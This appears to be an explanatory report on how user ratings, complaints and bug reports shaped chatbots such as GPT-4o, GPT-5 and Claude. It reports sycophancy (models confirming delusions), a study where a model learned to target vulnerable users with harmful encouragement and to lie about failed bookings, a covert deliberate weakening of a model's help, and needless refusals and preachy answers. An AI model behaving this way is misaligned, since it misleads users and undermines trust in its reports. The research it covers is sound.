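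Journalists have put more of the blame on user feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), also traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to a shift towards user feedback.

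OpenAI was training GPT-4o on user preferences well before April, according to passages from the Journal quoted by the blogger ziyunli. People involved in the training describe a method called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, in which ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but the model was popular with users. Engineers so kept relying on these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

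This history would help explain why GG was sycophantic and why the strange emails arrived in March. OpenAI says it introduced the additional thumbs reward in the April update, so that reward can't have caused either. How much the reward added to the sycophancy is unknown, because neither of OpenAI's posts gives its weight or describes an experiment that changed only that weight, like Meta's experiment with hearts.

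### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI's Model Spec already covered this behaviour. The passage Fortune quoted states that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". When someone asks for a critique of their work, the model should act as a firm sounding board and offer constructive criticism.

Agreement with the Model Spec was one factor in OpenAI's choice of reward signals, and the experts who did the vibe check knew the document well, but neither made a conflict with the Spec grounds for blocking a release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but mainly used them to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

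The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs ratings. OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-ups, so good ratings in the test partly reflected that training. To check whether the model was also flattering people, OpenAI needed a different measure, such as how often the model praised a bad plan.

User approval therefore outweighed a written rule, at least until the release, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to launch. But OpenAI's staff chose that reward and chose to trust the A/B test over their own experts. In the May post, the company accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly.

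User feedback also helped to expose the fault. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, and the person giving it may have just enjoyed a compliment. After the release, people could post and compare their conversations, see that ChatGPT was praising everyone, and explain what was wrong with that. These critics may well have been a minority, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and the people in the A/B test had liked the same model. OpenAI sided with the critics, whose complaint matched what it had already written in its Model Spec.

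### What OpenAI promised to change

Across the two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by staff;
- improve its A/B tests and its offline tests, which use a fixed set of messages;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
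- let volunteers try some versions before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback;
- let users choose between several default personalities.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI acted on the problem is in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with GPT-5 that August. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training to discourage it. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the main model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

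Those A/B tests addressed the gap that had let HH through, because OpenAI was now checking the answers themselves as well as whether people liked them. The size of the improvement is harder to judge. If OpenAI used similar scoring for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring detects. The improvement may also look larger because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which had been unusually sycophantic.

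OpenAI's later tests cover related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, includes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

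The August 2026 update also raised some doubt about OpenAI's promise to block launches. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of answers from the new GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's policies, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers in trials with real users, so it released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed.

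This closely resembles the situation OpenAI described in 2025, when it committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements even if A/B results were good. One important difference is that in 2026 OpenAI was looking for bad answers in the trials, whereas in 2025 it had relied on whether people liked the model. Another is that the new model did better on the self-harm test than the version ChatGPT had used in May 2026, which scored 85.2%.

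A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described alignment tests that the model had to pass before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced the tests as part of its safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. They show that OpenAI now makes some releases conditional on behaviour, but they are not evidence about flattery.

### Testing the whole Model Spec

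A test for sycophancy only detects sycophancy, so OpenAI could make the same mistake with any other part of the Model Spec that it does not test. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites the April update as a reason for third parties to do such checks.

OpenAI published its own set of tests almost 11 months after the May post. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 specific points and cover every policy section of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

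| Model | Answers that complied with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Some of the improvement over GPT-4o is to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since it trained the older models. The model that did the grading also got the highest score, and it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they don't reflect how important each point is or how often it comes up. There were fewer than three conversations per point on average, so a model could fail badly on flattery and still get a good overall score.

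### OpenAI's use of user signals since then

OpenAI never promised to stop training on thumbs ratings. In the May post, it defended them as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. Users' preferences therefore have some influence over which model answers, even if those preferences don't change the model itself.

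Commercial pressure to use such signals grew in the autumn of 2025. Some users found GPT-5 cold, a complaint that also contributed to the later dispute over GPT-4o's removal. Four employees told the Times that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

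In early December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that these signals included one-click feedback from users, rather than evaluations by professionals. Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. It was attractive because training GPT-4o on user signals had brought what one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

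OpenAI also uses feedback in a way that carries less risk of encouraging flattery. One of its tests for factual errors consists of old conversations in which users flagged a mistake. A grading model with web access checks the new model's answers. Users help decide which questions go into the test, but the grading model judges the answers, so pleasing users doesn't improve a model's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this test than GPT-5.5 Instant.

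In the same August 2026 report, OpenAI says its training data includes information that users provide or generate. The report does not list the reward signals OpenAI used, so outsiders can't tell whether it still rewards the models in ChatGPT directly for thumbs ratings, or how much weight it gives those ratings.

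## Do people rate highly what is good for them?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to text her sister after an argument. The chatbot writes a sharp message that takes her side, and she clicks thumbs-up and sends it. She may regret it the next morning, and it may affect whether the sisters are speaking a year later. The rating records only that she approved when she clicked, not whether she still approves on reflection or whether the advice was good for her.

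What pleases users immediately, what they still approve of later, and what is good for them are often the same. If a chatbot fixes a bug, its user is pleased immediately, is still pleased the next day, and is better off. But the three can also differ, as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update showed, and a company that trains on ratings needs to know when they do.

### People prefer advice that takes their side

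Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared how flattering advice affects people with how they rate it. They first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that on average the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

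Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read one reply. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Each person got advice that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table gives the average ratings from people who got the flattering advice, relative to those from people who got the critical advice.

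| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +15% | +9% |

After the live chats, the flattered participants also trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of the criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered ones.

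In the experiment with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People rated the supposed human more highly, but flattery affected their judgement to a similar degree whoever they thought had written it. Many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and people who mistake flattery for an honest assessment have no reason to mark it down.

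However, the critical advice was unusually harsh. In the live chats, one version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title). The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have disliked the critical model because it was unfair to them. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

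This is good evidence that people prefer flattery to blanket criticism. A tactful model that disagreed only when it had reason to might get better ratings than the critical one did. It would need only a small improvement to match the flattering one, since the gap in rated quality after the live chats was just under half a point on a seven-point scale.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

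These experiments don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

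A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They graded the risk of each type as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up |
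| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

The last two types depend heavily on how much the user defers to Claude, so someone who follows good advice without question could get the same grade as someone who follows bad advice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference isn't always a problem and stress that potential harm is not the same as actual harm.

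One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-level scale. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, because a grade of "mild" counts as agreement when the human chose "moderate", and the paper's main comparisons depend on distinguishing those two levels.

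Severe cases were rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three types, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the paper uses as an illustration, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

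Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with what the user already believed than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. When some users claimed that they were being stalked or had a divine mission, it replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, it called a user's partner "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back.

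The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, since many people who are misled never realise it or never come back to say so.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three types of distortion, that share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

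In cases of actual disempowerment, ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or made value judgements in ways that didn't fit their own values.

People do not always notice bad advice once they act on it. Many of those with false beliefs had acted on them, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most still believed they were right. The low-rated cases differed in that users regretted what they had done. The grading instructions counted an action as distorted only if the user regretted it and connected it to Claude's influence, as in "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired". Someone who has just typed that is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers defined these cases. They still show that a rating can reflect a user's later judgement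 if the bad outcome comes before the rating.

Regret doesn't measure welfare either. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits to psychological health or well-being. One of them, by Luettgau and colleagues, found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

Timing could also explain the higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential. The monthly share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Disempowerment potential also became more common over this period, rising sharply around June 2025. Conversations spread evenly over June to October 2025 would average about 83% positive, three points above the overall figure, even if users had no preference for disempowerment. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove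 this problem, but the paper uses a single average for the whole period. The researchers did check that the pattern held within different subject areas.

It is also impossible to know how the same users would have rated a better answer, and users who leave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are self-selected. The data are consistent with users liking validation. They are strong evidence against the idea that users reliably rate it poorly, since even people who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings.

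### Whether a reward model filters this out

Companies don't have to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train assistants, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to score them. Selecting the top-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates, a simple way to imitate stronger training, did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

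The reward model was therefore less biased than the thumbs data suggest, but it didn't correct the problem. Some of its choices are open to argument. In one conversation, a user who had a report due and hadn't eaten by early afternoon asked the AI to "just decide for me". The reward model gave 0.838 to an answer that told the user to stop and eat immediately, and −0.139 to one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The researchers counted the first answer as disempowering, but a hungry, overwhelmed person might reasonably prefer it and be better off with it.

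### Training on simulated users

A preference for bad answers does more damage once a company trains on it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in which user ratings were the only reward. A small Llama 3 model that already had safety training talked to users simulated, partly for ethical reasons, by another language model, which rated each conversation. The researchers trained the Llama model to produce more of what had earned good ratings, and repeated the process.

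In one setting, Williams and colleagues simulated users who told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and who gave high ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. The researchers then had only 2% of users respond this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. User descriptions hinted at who was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and to behave properly with everyone else, even when the descriptions did not call those vulnerable users gullible.

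The arithmetic shows why a small minority can be enough:

average reward = 0.98 × reward from most users + 0.02 × reward from vulnerable users

If the model can tell vulnerable users from other users, it can raise approval among the vulnerable without lowering it among the rest. A smaller minority gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but the answer a vulnerable user rates highest is the same whether such users are 2% of the total or all of it. The change is also easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vulnerable users are 2% of the total and targeting raises their approval from 20% to 90%. Overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a modest improvement in an A/B test.

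Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but not reliably.

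These results show that a model can learn to target people, but they don't show that deployed models do. Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful answers, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how many real people would reward them. Meta and OpenAI also combine user feedback with other rewards, which may prevent some of this targeting. The flattery in the April 2025 update was directed at users in general. The closest real evidence is that Claude users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, which makes the simulated users more plausible.

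### Is user feedback mostly noise?

All of this concerns people rewarding answers they shouldn't. A separate dispute is about whether their complaints are any use for fixing answers.

Liu and colleagues tested this with the follow-up messages they had studied in real chat logs. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint visible and once with only the original request. They then trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. With two models and two sources of chat logs, this gave four comparisons.

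Training on the versions that used the complaints gave better results in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. It gave worse results in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, and the largest drop was from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions. They concluded that this feedback is very informative about users but noisy as a training signal.

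Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers score the results. They planted errors in good answers so they knew exactly what needed fixing. In one example, they changed a database command to delete all users instead of inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the error. They also ran a version with complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often each model fixed the problem.

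| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| Planted errors, with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Real complaints, with feedback | 89% | 53% |

Feedback helped even when it indicated only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. In a smaller test, such feedback increased the share of planted errors that were fixed, by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

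Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where Gemini had fixed the problem only with feedback, and asked a stronger AI judge which answer was better. The judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for planted errors and 34% of the time for real complaints. In the remaining cases it preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. It did better with Qwen's answers, choosing the corrected one 80.9% of the time for planted errors and 54% for real complaints. This suggests that AI judges tend to miss the same errors that a model of similar ability can't fix unaided. The judges also gave too much credit for changes in style.

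Liu and colleagues used AI judges throughout, including on both benchmarks, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback. But if the judges were generally biased against feedback, that wouldn't explain why feedback helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other. Their explanation about clear instructions could still be right.

The newer study tested whether feedback helps a model revise an answer, but only assumed that the benefit would carry over to training. For the real complaints, an AI judge counted a problem as fixed if the new answer did what the user had asked for. That favours a model that was given the request, and it doesn't establish that the user was right. A human's verdicts on these cases agreed only weakly with the judge's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Agreement on planted errors was much higher, at 0.81.

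Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out all praise and the roughly half of complaints that reflected personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. They make a good case that specific complaints about errors are valuable, but thumbs-ups could still be a poor guide to whether an answer was good for someone.

### The faults users notice and the faults they like

Ratings work best for faults that users can see and that get in their way, such as a chart without labels, code that crashes or a misread question. Most negative feedback in ordinary chats seems to be about such faults. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers. Refusals were also about as common among answers that drew complaints as among the rest, so people were mainly objecting to answers that didn't do what they had asked.

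Users tend to give high ratings to faults that feel like good service, including agreement with a false belief, a confident verdict on someone the user has never understood, and help with a request the model should have refused. The harm may also fall on someone else. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the person who didn't get an apology had no say in how the advice was rated.

A thumbs-down is more informative than a thumbs-up when something is broken, but users can also give one to a model that is right. Participants rated criticism lower even in the imagined conflicts, where the Reddit community had agreed with the critics. A company that trained only on negative ratings would still teach its model to avoid saying true things that users don't want to hear.

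Users can't see some faults when they rate a response. Williams and colleagues simulated an assistant whose attempts to book tickets failed because of a software error hidden from users. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error and good ones when it claimed to have made the booking, so it learned to lie. When the researchers filtered the lies out of the training data, it learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

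## What do support tickets and bug reports change?

Most support tickets and bug reports help companies find faults, and fixing those faults usually doesn't change a model's values. Complaints about refusals and tone can change its values, because a company can often satisfy such complaints only by changing how cautious or blunt the model is.

### How companies handle a report

The design of a feedback form affects what a company learns. Frik and colleagues found that when forms listed preset complaints, the lists always covered output quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Reporting a legal problem usually took more effort than reporting anything else. The strange emails OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 would have fitted few of these categories, because the senders were not complaining.

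Staff or software must then group the reports. Some eBay users in the same study thought choosing a preset category would help their feedback reach the right people. That's a reasonable guess, but companies publish little about how they sort complaints.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to turn the failures users report in their bug tracker and support queue into evals, which are automated tests. Between 20 and 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with. Anthropic recommends prioritising by "user impact", which could mean how many people are affected or how badly. Anthropic doesn't mention how much a customer pays. Companies may well attend to their biggest customers first, as many software firms do, but that is an inference.

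Engineers then try to reproduce the failure, which is difficult when a model gives different answers to the same question. If they succeed, they can patch the software around the model, edit the system prompt, add a test, or put better answers into the training data. Anthropic has published examples of patches, prompt edits and new tests that followed complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic also reserve the right to train on some support conversations and bug reports, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular ticket was used in training.

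### Two investigations at Anthropic

By late August 2025, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers from Claude. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the model or had quietly changed it. Anthropic's internal checks had missed the problem, and the company found the causes only after numerous user reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

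There were three bugs, none of them in the model itself. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second was a misconfigured server that corrupted some answers. The third was a fault in a compiler (the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip), and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic dates one of the bugs from 5 August to 4 September in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanks users for "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the causes.

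Users can notice faults that tests miss because they send far more requests. Suppose a fault spoils 1% of answers at random. If a company runs 50 test questions once each, the chance that the fault affects none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If users send a million requests on the same day, the fault spoils about 10,000 answers. But each user sees only a few bad answers and can't tell a fault from bad luck. The 2025 bugs also produced different symptoms on different types of chip, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

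The second investigation concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a month of complaints to three changes the company had made.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default thinking effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tool |
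| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | The quality of code fell |

Testing failed to prevent these three problems for different reasons. Tests had shown that the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort, but Anthropic thought the faster answers were worth it. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The length limit had shown no harm in several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop.

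Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The deletion bug alone took more than a week to find and confirm. Fortune (2026) reported that during this time some customers cancelled their subscriptions, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and users complained that the company had "gaslit" them.

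Anthropic reversed the effects of all three changes and promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evals whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt. It credited the fixes to people who had used the product's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online. The more sensitive evals it had promised in 2025 did not catch the 2026 faults, though these faults were in the product around the model, not in the servers that run it.

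Neither investigation led Anthropic to change what Claude should value. In 2026, developers who used the same models directly through the API weren't affected. Only the change to thinking effort involved a tradeoff, between speed and intelligence. Anthropic lowered the effort after users complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen, then raised it again after users said they preferred intelligence to speed. Users could change the setting themselves, and Anthropic added notices telling them so, but most kept the default Anthropic had chosen.

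### When a complaint is the cause

Companies change their models often, and some users are always complaining, so almost any change follows a complaint about the thing that changed. That timing is weak evidence that the complaint caused the change. A company's own explanation is stronger evidence, especially if it admits a mistake, because companies also benefit from saying they listened to users. It also helps if the change matches the complaint in detail, or if the company quickly reverses something it had just defended. Internal records would be better still, but they rarely become public.

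A change that follows complaints is also much weaker evidence of their influence if the company had already planned it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we start out 50% confident that complaints influenced a company, and that under their influence it would have a 90% chance of loosening a filter within two months. If an earlier plan meant it had an 80% chance of doing so without their influence, seeing the filter loosened raises our confidence only to 53%. If that chance was 10%, our confidence rises to 90%.

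Users can also be wrong about whether anything has changed. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, complained that Claude had become preachy and had refused to help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious claims. When Grush repeated the same prompts to the same model in a new conversation, it wrote the story without objecting, so the first refusal may have been partly chance. In a poll of the article's readers (168 votes), 36% agreed that Claude had become far too preachy and 39% had had no problems.

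Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards to satisfy the US government, which had treated Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, as a security risk. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it did add a new classifier, a program that flags risky requests, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. But that change doesn't match Grush's complaint, which was about fiction and religious history and also involved other Claude models.

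### Two complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strict filters for biology and cybersecurity. When a filter caught a request, the system visibly switched to a less capable model. The filters also caught many harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

On 7 August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. The change cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons.

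The loosening after complaints is well documented, but the evidence that complaints caused it is weaker. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its launch announcement that the filters were stricter than ideal and that it aimed to reduce false alarms. Reports of blocked questions may have shown the company where to start, or made it move faster. They probably didn't persuade it that a question about a blood test should get an answer, because it had never intended to block such questions.

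A complaint about hidden limits in Fable 5 changed Anthropic's mind. Anthropic had disclosed, deep in the model's 319-page system card, that it would deliberately give weaker help with some advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Unlike the model's other filters, this one did not notify the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it would avoid helping the people most willing to break the company's terms.

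Researchers and developers, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, objected within hours to the company's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's capabilities. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the limits "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make them visible, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

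The evidence that complaints caused this change is strong, because Anthropic had defended the policy in writing, then reversed it in about a day and admitted the error. It kept the restriction but made it visible, which is more honest with users but may make the limit easier for a determined person to get around. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false alarms while it adjusted the filter.

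Users could not have exposed this policy through ordinary bug reports, because they had no way of knowing that an answer was deliberately weak. Critics learned of it from a document Anthropic published.

### Preaching and flattery

OpenAI responded most clearly to complaints about a scolding tone in March 2026, when it replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) describes a growing number of complaints that earlier versions sounded stiff and overbearing. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that it had heard feedback about needless refusals and preachy answers, and that the new model significantly reduced both.

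In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long arrow shot. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help, but first explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and arrow and gave a formula. In another example, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring them they weren't broken, which OpenAI called unhelpful. GPT-5.3 Instant dropped that opening but still told the user that their situation was not a personal failure, so the change was smaller than the announcement suggests.

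OpenAI named the complaint, and the examples match it closely, so user feedback likely influenced the change. OpenAI didn't disclose how many people had complained or through which channels. The link to users is still clearer here than when Meta reduced false refusals in its AI characters.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on difficult safety tests involving self-harm and forbidden sexual content. OpenAI didn't establish whether reducing refusals had caused the lower scores. It saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm in trials with real users and released the model, as it would again with GPT-5.6 in August.

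Removing caveats doesn't seem to have made the model overconfident about health. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, its overall score fell slightly, from 55.4% to 54.1%. It got better at expressing doubt when uncertainty could not be resolved and at asking for important missing information, but worse at asking about a person's circumstances before referring them elsewhere.

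The only evidence that complaints about flattery changed a model is often an edit to its system prompt. The system prompt Anthropic published for Claude 4 in May 2025 told the model never to begin an answer by praising the user's question. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering version of GPT-4o only a month earlier, perhaps too late for Anthropic to retrain Claude in response, so Anthropic may have added the line as a quick fix. But Anthropic had been testing its models for sycophancy since 2022 and may have had its own reasons for adding it.

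A prompt for Claude Code goes further, instructing the model to put technical accuracy ahead of validating the user's beliefs. *Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces the prompt, which lists "You're absolutely right" as a phrase to avoid. Such a specific instruction suggests that somebody had seen Claude overuse the phrase. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) reads such prompts as lists of things that a model used to do before its makers told it to stop. But the prompts don't show whether a customer or an employee noticed the problem.

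### How a complaint outlasts the model

Developers may remove instructions from a system prompt when they switch to a new model. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the prompts before and after Anthropic moved Claude Code to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic cut the prompt from 188 lines to 169, removed a rule against adding comments to code, and softened an instruction to answer in fewer than four lines. Its author thinks training had made some of the corrections unnecessary. If so, the complaints behind those corrections now influence the model itself, and people can't find them by reading the prompt.

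Anthropic had softened an earlier strict limit on the length of Claude Code's answers, but in April 2026 it imposed one again and had to withdraw it four days later.

A complaint can have its most lasting effect when engineers turn it into a test. They take the conversation that went wrong, define what would count as success, and ideally write a reference answer to show that the task is possible. They then run the test on each new version of the model. Anthropic distinguishes tests of what a model can't yet do well, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. Once a model reliably passes a test that it once did poorly on, the company can add that test to the regression suite, and any later version that repeats the mistake will fail it.

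OpenAI built a test from factual errors that users had flagged. GPT-5.3 Instant made 22.5% fewer errors on it than earlier models when it could use the web and 9.6% fewer when it couldn't. Five months later, OpenAI was still using a test of this kind for GPT-5.6.

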